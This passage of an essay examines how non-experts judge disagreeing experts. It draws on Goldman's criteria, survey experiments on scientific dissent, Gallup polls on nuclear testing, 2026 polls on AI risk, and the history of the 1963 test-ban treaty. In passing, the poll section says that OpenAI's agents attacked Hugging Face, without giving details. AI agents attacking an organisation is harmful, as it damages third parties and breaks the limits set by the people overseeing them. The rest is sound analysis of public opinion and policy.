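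Novices have trouble judging experts by their arguments because they cannot check most of the premises. Goldman thinks a listener can still notice when one expert answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered, which suggests that the first knows more. Pauling did better than Teller by this test in their 1958 television debate, even though Teller was better on camera. Goldman warns that quick, smooth answers may show only that someone is used to debating. Hinton and LeCun usually answer each other in separate interviews, so the public seldom sees whether either has a reply to the other's best point.

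Credentials are easier to check. For Goldman, a degree or a prize means that established members of a field think someone has mastered its methods and accepted facts. Pauling and Teller were both eminent, but neither was a geneticist. Hinton and LeCun share a Turing Award. A newspaper reader might treat Hinton's 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics as a tie-breaker, but he won it for work on neural networks, not for forecasting their effects on humanity. No established field certifies people in such forecasting. Most of the AI researchers in Field's survey barely knew one of the central ideas behind the extinction warning.

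Conflicts of interest can help the public judge experts when only one side has them. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38 percent of studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. A reader who knows nothing about cancer can reasonably give less weight to the company-sponsored studies. In the test-ban dispute, Teller had a laboratory to protect. Pauling did not, but his critics accused him of Communist sympathies, and in 1960 a Senate subcommittee questioned him about who had collected signatures for his petition. In the AI dispute, both camps have money or reputations at stake. Goldman adds that a whole field may share a bias, which would make its members' agreement weaker evidence than it appears.

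Goldman thinks an expert's past record may be the best evidence. His example is a prediction that Santa Fe, New Mexico, will see a solar eclipse on April 22, 2130. Only an expert can judge the prediction now, but anyone in Santa Fe can check it on the day. Someone who repeatedly gets such predictions right must know something that others don't.

But people often need to decide before they can check the experts' forecasts. In 1958 nobody could yet check Teller's forecast of a completely clean bomb. Pauling's forecast was even harder to check, because nobody can identify most of the people whom fallout killed, even decades later. With AI, the record is also biased in favor of the optimist. Each year without a catastrophe may look like evidence for LeCun, although Hinton doesn't expect a catastrophe until AI is considerably more capable. And if everyone died, nobody would be left to see that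 Hinton had been right.

Philosophers still disagree about whether tests like Goldman's are effective. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues that judging the experts' reliability will not dependably lead a novice to a better-justified opinion. *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* is more hopeful, arguing that ordinary citizens can judge which scientists to trust about climate change. It blames their failures on irresponsible media, social circles divided by party and a tendency to judge risks by their cultural values. But climate change is a relatively easy case because nearly all the qualified people are on one side. When both sides have prizewinners, plausible arguments and mixed records, the pessimistic view is more convincing.

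### Why ten experts may count as two

Counting experts seems to avoid these difficulties. Suppose someone starts with a 10 percent probability that a technology is seriously dangerous, or odds of 1 to 9. Suppose also that an expert is three times as likely to warn the public if the danger is real as if it isn't, and three times as likely to reassure the public if it isn't real as if it is. Each warning then multiplies the odds by three, and each reassurance divides them by three.

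One warning and one reassurance cancel out, leaving the odds at 1 to 9. A debate between two equally credible experts therefore shouldn't change the estimate of a viewer who can't assess their arguments. But if eight experts warn and two reassure, and all ten reached their views independently, the odds rise by a factor of 3⁸ ÷ 3², or 729. They become 729 to 9, or 81 to 1, a probability of almost 99 percent.

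Independence does most of the work here. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he does. Hearing from a thousand followers tells a listener nothing beyond what the guru has already said. To show this, Goldman considers two experts, *X* and *Y*, who both believe a hypothesis *H*. Their joint testimony multiplies the odds on *H* by

P(*X* believes *H*, if *H* is true) ÷ P(*X* believes *H*, if *H* is false)

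times

P(*Y* agrees with *X*, if *H* is true) ÷ P(*Y* agrees with *X*, if *H* is false).

If *Y* is just as likely to agree with *X* when *X* is wrong as when *X* is right, the second fraction equals 1 and *Y*'s opinion gives no further evidence about whether *X* is right. This is true even if *Y* agrees with *X* only 40 percent of the time. *Y*'s agreement supports *X* only to the extent that *Y* would have noticed a mistake.

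Most real experts are somewhere between a follower and an independent witness. Suppose that, once one member of a camp has spoken, each further colleague agrees 80 percent of the time if the view is right and 60 percent if it's wrong. Each agreement then multiplies the odds that the view is right by only 4/3. Eight warnings against two reassurances now raise the odds of danger by (4/3)⁶, or about 5.6, and the probability of danger is 38 percent instead of 99. It is lower because the ten experts learned from much the same evidence.

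Scientists in one field usually share evidence. They study the same textbooks, attend the same conferences and often read the same few papers on a question outside their own specialty. Many signers of Pauling's petition presumably relied on a few geneticists. Employees of one AI company who sign a letter together have talked to each other about it, and some joined the company because they already agreed.

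A colleague's agreement counts for more if the colleague looked hard for flaws in the argument before accepting it. By this standard, Ernest Lawrence's agreement with the other American experts in Geneva in 1958 counted for more than another signature on Pauling's petition, because he had come to the talks opposed to a ban. Goldman concludes that a small group of reliable and independent experts can outweigh a large group that depends on a few leaders. But novices seldom know which experts depend on others, so even a careful count of experts may do little to help them decide which side to believe.

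### Experiments on disagreement

People don't seem to make calculations like these. A few dissenters can sway public opinion much more than their numbers justify. *Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy* (Aklin and Urpelainen, 2014) reports a survey experiment that gave 1,000 Americans different accounts of how much scientists agreed about an environmental problem. Even small minorities of skeptical scientists made people doubt the problem and reduced support for dealing with it, whatever the respondent's social and economic background.

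Support was highest among people who heard nothing about the scientific debate. Aklin and Urpelainen infer that people assume almost all scientists agree until told otherwise. If so, a campaign for a new rule may gain little by announcing that most scientists support it, because the announcement also reveals that some do not. Opponents of the rule would need only enough scientists on their side for the public to notice, not a majority. But the experiment recorded people's answers right after they read about dissent, and people may react less strongly to a dispute they have known about for years.

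Newspapers and broadcasters can make a small minority look bigger by quoting one expert from each side. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested whether people can correct for this when they know the real numbers. He recruited 402 Americans online and showed each how a panel of leading economists had voted on one of four statements. Some participants saw only the percentages, and others also saw short comments from one economist who agreed and one who disagreed.

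| Statement | Agree | Uncertain | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A carbon tax cuts emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules | 93% | 5% | 2% |
| Letting taxis charge more at busy times benefits consumers | 86% | 10% | 4% |
| Automation is a central reason for stagnant wages | 40% | 35% | 24% |
| A higher minimum wage makes it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs | 38% | 27% | 36% |

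Among other questions, Koehler asked how likely two economists picked at random from the panel were to share an opinion. The right answer is about 87 percent for the carbon tax and 35 percent for the minimum wage. On the two statements with strong agreement, participants who had read the opposing comments saw less agreement on the panel and were less willing to say that the economists agreed enough to guide government policy. The panel's percentages were on the same screen as the comments, so the participants could have avoided the mistake.

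The effect was modest, and it was small or absent where the economists really were divided. That limits how much false balance can explain about nuclear testing or AI, since experts never split 93 percent to 2 in either dispute. It could still distort the public's view of narrower questions. Geneticists in the 1950s largely agreed that radiation causes harmful mutations, but viewers of the Pauling debate saw one scientist on each side. Most of the AI researchers in Field's survey thought their profession should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but a debate between LeCun and Bengio would not show that agreement.

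The order of the comments also mattered. Asked whether there was enough agreement to guide policy, participants gave a rating of 3.25 on a five-point scale when the economist who agreed came first, and 2.87 when the dissenter did. The expert an editor quotes first may therefore have a small advantage.

Some people decide whether a scientist is an expert only after they hear the scientist's conclusion. Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman (2011), in *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus*, invented scientists with doctorates and professorships at leading universities. Some participants read an excerpt in which the scientist called something a serious risk, and others read one in which the same scientist called the risk low. The researchers then asked participants whether the scientist was a trustworthy and knowledgeable expert.

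The answers depended heavily on the participants' values. Kahan and colleagues compared "egalitarian communitarians", who favor equality and collective responsibility, with "hierarchical individualists", who favor established authority and self-reliance. According to The Journalist's Resource, 88 percent of the egalitarian communitarians thought a scientist who stressed the dangers of global warming was an expert, and 86 percent of the hierarchical individualists thought the same of one who played them down. When the scientist called concealed handguns highly risky, 80 percent of the egalitarian communitarians thought he was an expert, compared with 23 percent of the hierarchical individualists.

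This is a serious problem for Goldman's test of credentials, because the scientists' credentials did not change. Even people who use the test honestly may look harder for faults in the résumé of someone they disagree with. The result also suggests that adding more eminent names to a statement will do little to persuade readers whose values already incline them against it.

Other experiments give more reason for hope. *The Gateway Belief Model* describes a test with 6,301 Americans. Learning how far scientists agree changed participants' perception of the consensus and then their attitudes, which predicted their support for action. Northwestern University's *The Dangers of Balanced Climate Change Reporting* describes later work on false balance, in which stating the broader consensus led readers to give less weight to climate change deniers. These results are hard to reconcile with Aklin and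 Urpelainen's view that consensus helps only when almost no dissent is heard. One possible explanation is that most Americans had already heard a great deal of dissent about climate change, so news of a consensus corrected a mistaken impression of how far scientists agree.

Neither remedy would help much with AI, because there is no comparable consensus to announce. A reporter could truthfully say that the median researcher in 2023 put the chance of extinction or a similar disaster at 5 percent, but some readers would find that reassuring and others terrifying. Experiments on AI have also mostly tested warnings rather than disagreement, and neither Hoes and Gilardi's experiments nor Field's set one eminent scientist against another.

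### What Americans thought about nuclear tests

Gallup asked Americans about nuclear tests repeatedly between 1954 and 1963 but seldom used the same wording, so any single percentage from these polls is a poor measure of public opinion.

| When | What Gallup asked about | Against testing, or for the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 1954 | Stopping hydrogen-bomb tests | About 20% |
| October 1956 | Stopping hydrogen-bomb tests | 24% |
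| Spring 1957 | Stopping if every other country, including Russia, does | 63% |
| April 1958 | The United States stopping its tests | 29% |
| Late 1959 | Extending the existing halt for another year | 77% |
| Summer 1961 | Resuming American tests | 26% |
| November 1961 | Resuming American tests in the atmosphere | 45% |
| August 1963 | The Senate approving the partial test ban | 63% |

Support for a halt appears to fall sharply between 1957 and 1958, but most of the fall probably comes from a change in the question. The 1957 question was about a halt that everyone would observe, and the 1958 question was about what the United States should do. The Soviet Union had just announced a halt of its own when Gallup asked in 1958, and most Americans still didn't want to follow. In the months between the two polls, Sputnik went into orbit, Teller and Latter published their article in *Life*, and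 Teller debated Pauling on television, but the fall in support doesn't show that Teller persuaded the country.

Once the Americans, British and Soviets had all stopped testing, 77 percent of Americans wanted the halt to continue. By the summer of 1961, with the Geneva talks making little progress, 55 percent wanted the United States to resume testing, though the Soviet Union had not yet done so. The Soviet Union then broke the moratorium and exploded a 50-megaton bomb, which gave Americans a reason to retaliate but also reminded them of fallout. They split almost evenly over American tests in the atmosphere, with 44 percent in favor and 45 percent against.

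In 1955 only 17 percent of people could correctly define fallout, but by 1957, 52 percent told Gallup that it was a real danger. Many seem to have agreed both with Pauling that fallout was dangerous and with Teller that the Soviet Union might take advantage of an American halt. A joint ban dealt with both concerns, which probably explains why it was so much more popular.

### Two audiences that heard the AI arguments

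The closest AI equivalent to the Pauling debate took place in Toronto on June 22, 2023. At the Munk Debates, a Canadian series that polls its audience before and after each event, Bengio and Max Tegmark argued that AI research and development poses an existential threat. LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argued that it doesn't. About 67 percent of the audience agreed with the motion beforehand and about 64 percent afterwards. The side that gains votes wins, so LeCun and Mitchell won even though most of the audience still disagreed with them.

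That small change is close to what the odds example predicts for two credible speakers on each side. In March 2026, a Harvard audience that heard mainly from one side changed its views more. Nate Soares spoke for 13 minutes about the book he wrote with Yudkowsky, and the physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising objections he had collected from colleagues. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. About 180 people attended, and 89 of them answered the same survey before and after.

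Respondents' average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Of the 89 people, 54 didn't change their answer, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it. The median rose from 50 to 70 percent, but this overstates the change because respondents chose among seven ranges and the median moved from one range to the next.

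Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of those who had previously heard only a little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. All the groups had started with similar estimates, so a lower starting point does not explain the newcomers' increase. The newcomers also became more confident, though after only an hour.

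Soares co-wrote the study of his own talk, and the audience had chosen to attend an event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Some may have felt they were expected to give a higher answer. The study also had no comparison group that heard LeCun for an hour, and he might have moved newcomers just as far in the other direction. The most useful result may be that people who already knew the arguments were hard to persuade, which suggests that opinions will settle as the dispute becomes familiar.

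### The polls of September and October 2026

Pollsters asked Americans about AI several times in the weeks after Amodei called for a slowdown and Trump called the fears a hoax. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a Politico poll of 2,064 adults from September 13 to 15. Seventeen percent thought it almost certain that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20 percent saw a significant risk and 26 percent a moderate one. Forty-eight percent wanted to pause development because AI was already good enough, while 31 percent wanted it to continue.

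At the end of the month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 percent of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Eighty-six percent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9 percent opposed it. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported an October AP-NORC Center poll in which 64 percent said AI was developing too fast and 8 percent said too slow.

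The answer options matter here too. Quinnipiac gave people four options on the pace of development. Thirty percent chose to stop work on powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and 47 percent chose to slow down. Politico essentially asked people to choose between pausing and continuing, which would have been hard for the many people who want to slow down but not stop. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

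News coverage may have raised the September figures, but concern about AI wasn't new. In July 2023, 70 percent of American voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The share of people who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives hardly changed between Quinnipiac's March and September polls, although OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in between.

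### Taking a side or being careful

The 73 percent may include many people who don't side with Hinton and Bengio. Someone who thinks there is a 5 percent chance of extinction could easily be "somewhat concerned" that AI could "potentially" threaten human survival, and so could many people who consider extinction very unlikely. More Americans told Quinnipiac they worried about people using AI to harm humanity (52 percent) than about AI agents doing so on their own (33 percent). Marcus, who doubts that AI could kill everyone, would probably give the same answer as the majority.

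Independent safety standards appeal to both camps. LeCun says that AI can be safe with proper standards, and Jordan wants better engineering. The public disagrees with LeCun more clearly about pace. He opposes a slowdown, while 77 percent of respondents in the Quinnipiac poll wanted to stop or slow down. They may simply think it is wise to wait when experts cannot agree whether something is safe, so the poll does not show that they compared LeCun's argument with Hinton's and rejected it.

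Their distrust of the companies fits this explanation. Seventy-four percent told Quinnipiac they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, even though Amodei and Altman had just become the best-known people asking for a slowdown. In the Politico poll, about half thought AI leaders who warned of extinction were sincere, and 26 percent thought the warnings were marketing. People can think a warning is sincere and still not want the person giving it to be in charge. For someone with that view, a rule that independent testers enforce makes more sense than a promise from the companies.

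The public also seems to be more cautious about AI than specialists are. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) cites a comparison of American voters with AI experts in which both groups favored regulation, but the voters considered large-scale risks to society more likely and more serious. The public may know too little to judge how likely these risks are, but how much risk to accept in return for faster progress is partly a matter of values, on which experts have no special authority.

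The nuclear polls show that caution can lead people to support limits or oppose them. In 1957 and 1958 many Americans thought it cautious to stop testing if the Soviet Union also stopped, and equally cautious to continue if it might not. Trump's argument about China appeals to the second kind of caution, but so far it has been less persuasive than the Soviet threat was. In the AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said this about competing with China. Pollsters would learn more by asking whether the United States should slow down even if China did not.

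### Opinions and votes

What people tell pollsters may have little effect on how they vote. In 1956 the Democratic candidate for president, Adlai Stevenson, called for an end to hydrogen-bomb tests. The Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, then praised the idea in a letter to President Eisenhower, which embarrassed Stevenson. Stevenson lost 41 of the 48 states. Eisenhower would very likely have won anyway, but the result gave other politicians little reason to think that supporting a test ban would win elections.

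Letters can also give politicians a different impression from polls. In the summer of 1963, mail to Congress ran about fifteen to one against the partial test ban. Gallup found that far more people supported the treaty than opposed it, but opponents evidently cared enough to write. Kennedy encouraged a citizens' committee to campaign for the treaty, and by September the pollster Louis Harris found that 81 percent approved. The day after the Senate vote, a crowd in Billings, Montana, applauded so warmly when Kennedy mentioned the treaty that he made peace a larger theme of his tour.

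AI has not yet divided the parties as climate change has. In the Politico poll, 70 percent of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60 percent of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. The gap was a little wider on support for a pause, which was 58 percent among Harris voters and 44 percent among Trump voters. If the findings of Kahan and colleagues apply to AI, the gap could grow once voters see a warning about extinction as a sign of someone's party. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that competing interpretations of AI can create coalitions and policy demands, and notes that even leading experts range from highly optimistic to highly pessimistic.

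For now, many voters worry about AI for other reasons. Ron Theusch, a truck driver from rural Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. About as many people wanted the government to protect workers as wanted it to keep AI under human control. Data centers also became an issue in several of the autumn's major races, but a voter who opposes one nearby may be thinking about electricity bills or noise.

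In the AP-NORC poll, 67 percent disapproved of how Trump was handling AI, but few thought either party had an advantage on the issue. Some of those who disapproved presumably dislike most of what Trump does, so the figure does not show how many would change their vote over AI.

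## Does a split among experts delay a norm?

Polls in both disputes found majority support for limits that governments had not adopted. Disagreement among experts may be one reason. The nuclear case tests this idea better because its outcome is known. Nehru called for a halt to testing in April 1954, and the first treaty came nine years later.

Disagreement among experts could delay a norm by giving officials a respectable reason to wait, shifting the argument from what is right to what is technically certain, and letting each faction in a government call on its own scientist. If a rule passes anyway, it may be narrower, avoiding whatever the experts disputed. All of this happened in the test-ban talks. But the Soviet Union also resisted inspections and American generals wanted new warheads, so the talks might have taken nine years even if every American physicist had agreed.

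### How disagreement slowed Washington

*Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966), which draws on interviews with Eisenhower, Bethe, Teller and many others, ranks the agencies of Eisenhower's government by their attitude to a test ban. The Atomic Energy Commission had the most doubts, followed by the Defense Department. The CIA was near the middle, the State Department leaned toward a ban, and Killian's science committee favored it most. In Congress, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy got its information mainly from the commission, and the Senate Foreign Relations Committee mainly from the State Department. Each tended to share its source's views.

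The American government made decisions slowly. In 1959 a technical conference accepted nearly everything the American scientists had proposed, yet the American ambassador needed a month and a half to get permission to accept its report. Officials had also drafted a complete treaty, but the agencies could not agree to present it, and Eisenhower did not insist. The United States presented a complete treaty only after Kennedy took office.

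Calling another technical conference let officials avoid deciding whether to pursue a test ban treaty. Jacobson and Stein describe the 1959 conferences as acceptable both to officials who wanted a treaty and to those who seriously doubted that one was wise. Haas (1992), introducing a journal issue on experts and governments, notes that leaders may use technical information to justify a "wait and watch" policy and leave the responsibility to someone else.

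Expert disagreement adds to the delay only if it holds back an official who would otherwise have acted, since one who is determined to wait can usually find another reason. Historians differ on whether Eisenhower would have acted. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, describe him as personally interested in halting tests. Jacobson and Stein found that he saw little security advantage in a ban by itself and doubted that the Soviet Union would accept one on American terms.

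The talks became more technical. Barth (1998) reports in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* that at a conference in late 1959, American and Soviet scientists disagreed along national lines about instruments, theories and the interpretation of data. Jacobson and Stein think the scientists' governments had given them an impossible task by asking them to settle the controversies that had stalled the diplomats.

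They also think that open partisans like Pauling and Teller confused officials less than quieter advisers did. Anyone could see the politics in what Pauling and Teller said, but it was much harder to notice when an adviser chose an optimistic or pessimistic figure from the range of scientific uncertainty, especially since a number looks precise.

But much of the deadlock was about who would run the monitoring system, not about seismology. By the end of 1960 the negotiators had agreed on a preamble, seventeen articles and two annexes. They were still arguing over who would staff the control posts and who would sit on the seven-member commission in charge of them. The West wanted three Western members, two from the Soviet side and two uncommitted. The Soviet Union wanted three from each side and one uncommitted.

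The change from Eisenhower to Kennedy is the closest thing to an experiment on this question. Scientists disagreed as much under Kennedy as they had under Eisenhower, but decisions came faster. Kennedy's appointees agreed more about a ban, and in 1961 the government created an Arms Control and Disarmament Agency with its own scientific advisers. Jacobson and Stein credit the faster decisions mostly to Kennedy's own drive. If they are right, expert disagreement delays a hesitant leader much more than a determined one.

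### When the advice was not divided

The split also cannot explain the first years of delay. In May 1954 nearly all of Eisenhower's scientific advice on nuclear weapons came through Strauss, who opposed a ban. That month Eisenhower told the National Security Council that accepting a moratorium could put the Russians on the spot. "Everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers," he said. But he was reluctant to oppose the Atomic Energy Commission, and he did not accept one.

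In 1954 the consensus inside the government was against a test ban, and the dissenters were people like Rabi. The disagreement among physicists properly reached the White House in late 1957, through Rabi and then Killian. Less than a year later, Eisenhower announced a suspension of tests. For supporters of a ban, divided advice was much better than united advice against one. People who say that dissent delays a norm usually have the opposite case in mind, in which a few dissenters spoil a consensus in favor of the norm.

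Disagreement also helped keep the negotiations going. Jacobson and Stein write that decisions by committee had a "gyroscopic effect" that made it almost impossible for agencies that disliked the talks to break them off once they had begun.

### Other explanations for the nine years

If Soviet refusal of inspections was the main cause of the delay, we would expect the Soviet Union to have rejected any number of inspections that the United States could accept, whatever American scientists believed. The two sides' figures are in Time's *Test Ban Chronology* and in Burr and Montford.

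| Date | Yearly inspections the United States wanted | Yearly inspections the Soviet Union offered |
|---|---|---|
| August 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| November 1961 | About 20 | None |
| End of 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| February 1963 | 7 | 2 or 3 |

The Soviet Union never offered more than three on-site inspections a year. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position", and better methods of telling earthquakes from nuclear tests would not have removed that worry.

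But the American number did depend on what experts thought. The figure of 20 came from a plan to inspect a fifth of the unidentified tremors in the Soviet Union, which implies about 100 a year. If seismologists had already known how few Soviet earthquakes could be mistaken for explosions, Eisenhower could have accepted three inspections. The British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, told Kennedy that the failure to get a treaty in 1960 was "all the fault of the American 'big hole' obsession", meaning Albert Latter's theory that a cavity could muffle a bomb. Macmillan badly wanted a treaty and was probably too generous to the Soviet side, but he was right about when expert doubts did the most harm to the talks.

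If military demand for new warheads was instead the main cause of the delay, the armed forces should have kept the tests they most needed, and better monitoring should have changed their position little. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that the United States could stay superior only through "an energetic test program in all environments". They lost atmospheric testing, so their wishes did not decide everything, but they kept underground testing. Monitoring improved in the late 1960s, but no comprehensive ban followed, and the laboratories turned to the argument about reliability. For some opponents, doubts about detection were probably an extra argument for a conclusion they had already reached.

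The U-2 crisis is simpler to judge as a cause of delay, because its effect depends on how close a treaty was at the time. By the spring of 1960 the negotiators had agreed on the outline of a ban that exempted small underground tests, which a temporary moratorium would cover. They left the number of inspections and the length of the moratorium to a summit in Paris. On May 1 the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and the summit collapsed. Yet in August the two sides were still 17 inspections apart, and conservative Republicans in the Senate were demanding a system that nobody could evade. The negotiators probably lost a good chance at a treaty that was still unfinished, and the crisis cannot explain why there was no ban in the six years before it.

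Kennedy's conciliatory speech in June 1963 and Khrushchev's worsening quarrel with China seem to have done at least as much to end the delay as the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which is said to have frightened both leaders into agreement. Khrushchev's position changed only partly in the months after the crisis. By the end of 1962 he was again offering two or three inspections, but until late spring 1963 he rejected a ban limited to the atmosphere, the oceans and space, which the United States and Britain had formally proposed in August 1962.

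The experts' dispute over underground tests cannot be the main reason that atmospheric testing remained legal until 1963. A ban on tests in the air needed no inspectors. In November 1958, Senator Albert Gore proposed concentrating on a partial ban and argued that the United States could police an atmospheric one with its own instruments. The United States suggested a partial ban in 1959, 1961 and 1962, but Khrushchev kept refusing. When he accepted in July 1963, American scientists disagreed as much as they had the previous August.

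American officials share some of the blame. In 1959 they asked for fairly extensive controls even on a partial ban. Early in 1962 some of Kennedy's advisers wanted him to cancel his planned atmospheric tests if the Soviet Union would accept an atmospheric ban. The State and Defense departments insisted on a comprehensive ban, and divided governments often find it easier to repeat an old demand than to agree on a new one.

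The dispute had a much clearer effect on the content of the treaty. The negotiators left out underground tests, the subject of the experts' longest argument, which removed the need for on-site inspections, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. The US arms control agency's history, in the LBJ Library's *Comprehensive Test Ban* (2025), attributes the failure to get a comprehensive ban in 1963 to the dispute over verification. Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, blamed political and military conservatism on both sides. Both explanations are plausible, because conservative officials could use the dispute to oppose a comprehensive ban whether or not it had persuaded them. Jacobson and Stein doubt that the Senate would have approved a comprehensive treaty even if Khrushchev had signed one.

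The narrowing of the treaty was a serious loss for people who had wanted to end the arms race, though the treaty was still close to what those who had wanted to end fallout had asked for. An article in The New York Review of Books called the treaty "a bonanza for the military and its industrial allies", because designers learned to do underground almost everything they had done in the open air, including developing missiles that carry several warheads.

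### How much agreement experts need

Haas's concept of an epistemic community is more precise than "expert unity". He defines it as a network of recognized experts who share values, beliefs about causes, standards of evidence and a policy goal. Officials turn to such a network when they face a problem they do not understand, often after a shock. Its members then explain the problem, suggest what the government's interests are, and may gain posts from which they can keep influencing policy.

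Physicists as a whole were not an epistemic community in this sense. Bethe's and Teller's camps largely shared standards of evidence, and Bethe accepted Latter's theory of muffled explosions even though it damaged his own cause. But the camps wanted different policies. The group around Bethe, Rabi and Killian fits the definition much better. After Sputnik its members got a permanent place in the government, which Haas thinks such a group needs.

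Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, applies the idea to the American experts who developed the theory of nuclear arms control. Their central claim was that both superpowers would be safer if neither could hope to win by striking first. Politicians and Soviet specialists adopted some of the group's ideas, and in 1972 the two countries signed a treaty limiting missile defenses. Teller, who had wanted missile defenses for years, never joined this consensus and could not prevent the treaty.

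Adler found that even this successful group consisted of factions with enough in common to oppose the same rivals. His case suggests that an epistemic community does not need the agreement of a whole profession if its own members agree on a few main points and officials listen to them.

Agreement among experts may not be what causes governments to act, however. Haas cites John Ikenberry's study of economists who planned the postwar economy, which found that experts could agree only on matters removed from political fights. If this is generally true, experts may agree because a subject is uncontroversial, and governments may act for the same reason.

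### Nuclear use, ozone and climate

The norm against using nuclear weapons developed while experts disagreed about their use. In June 1945 a group of Chicago scientists led by James Franck urged the government not to use the bomb on Japan without warning. Four senior physicists, including Lawrence, Oppenheimer and Fermi, advised that they saw no acceptable alternative to military use. In the 1950s some strategists argued that the United States could fight limited nuclear wars. In 1955 Eisenhower said he saw no reason not to use nuclear weapons on military targets "exactly as you would use a bullet".

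The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argued in a 1999 article on the "nuclear taboo" that a sense of moral prohibition restrained American leaders anyway, even against enemies that could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. She traced it largely to public protest and pressure from other countries. Later survey experiments by Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino cast doubt on how deeply the public holds the taboo. About half of the Americans they surveyed preferred a nuclear strike on a terrorist laboratory when it was twice as likely to succeed as a conventional one. Still, no government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

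Experts mattered less to the norm against using nuclear weapons because people can understand that destroying a city is terrible, and know when it has happened, without help from physicists or seismologists. Governments could also observe the norm while keeping their weapons, so they gave up less than they would under a test ban.

The ozone treaty is a harder case. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, were destroying the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone over Antarctica, which nobody had predicted. Some researchers blamed chlorine from CFCs, while others suspected winds or solar activity. Aircraft flew into the hole in August and September 1987 and collected strong evidence that chlorine was to blame.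 Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on September 16, before the scientists announced their findings.

Most atmospheric scientists accepted that CFCs release chlorine high in the atmosphere and that chlorine destroys ozone, but they disagreed about how fast the loss would be and whether chlorine explained the ozone hole. The ozone negotiators did not ignore this science. Haas treats the negotiations as a success for an epistemic community, and they show that partial agreement among experts can be enough for a norm.

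The industry's position helped too. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, had accepted the idea of international limits in 1986. The treaty at first required only a 50% cut by the end of the 1990s, and governments could tighten it as evidence improved. In 1990 they agreed to phase out the main CFCs.

Scientific agreement has not been enough to cut the world's carbon emissions. By the mid-1990s the UN's climate panel had found a discernible human influence on climate, yet carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now more than 60 percent higher than in 1990. In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway attribute much of the American delay to a small group of eminent physicists. One of them, Frederick Seitz, was a former president of the National Academy of Sciences who had run a research program for a tobacco company. He,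 Robert Jastrow and William Nierenberg founded an institute in 1984 to support President Ronald Reagan's missile defense plan, and it later attacked climate science. None of the three was a leading researcher on global warming, but their reputations gave them access to newspapers and the White House.

The sociologist Reiner Grundmann accepts much of the evidence in the book but rejects its explanation. He argues that Oreskes and Conway wrongly assume that governments act once people understand the science. In July 1997 the US Senate resolved by 95 to 0 that the country should not sign a climate treaty that exempted developing countries or seriously harmed the American economy. The vote supports Grundmann, because a senator could accept everything the climate scientists said and still vote for the resolution.

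Grundmann explains the worldwide delay better, since emissions also rose in countries where organized doubt had little influence. Replacing coal and oil costs far more than replacing the gas in a spray can. Oreskes and Conway are more convincing about the United States, where politicians who disliked the cost could cite doubt as a more respectable reason to object.

Agreement among experts is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a norm. It helps most when ordinary people cannot see the harm, when a government must rely on technical means to detect violations, and when leaders are undecided. The burden of the rule and the number of governments or companies that must accept it can easily matter more. A handful of well-known cases is too few to measure these effects, and people remember the ozone treaty partly because such successes are rare.

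### What dissenters contribute

Delaying a proposed rule does harm only if the rule is a good one. In the 1970s molecular biologists agreed quickly on limits to their own research and probably went too far. In 1974 a group of them asked colleagues to pause certain experiments that combined genes from different species, because they feared creating dangerous microbes. Nearly everyone complied. The following year scientists met at Asilomar in California to discuss safety rules, and in 1976 the US National Institutes of Health issued strict ones. James Watson, a co-discoverer of DNA's structure who had signed the original request, soon called the restrictions unnecessary. The experiments proved much safer than people had feared, and the institutes relaxed most of the rules within a few years.

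This is an argument for listening to dissenters, but not necessarily for waiting until they agree. The biologists accepted a short pause on limited evidence, learned more and then loosened the rules. They could do so because a pause of a year or two did little damage.

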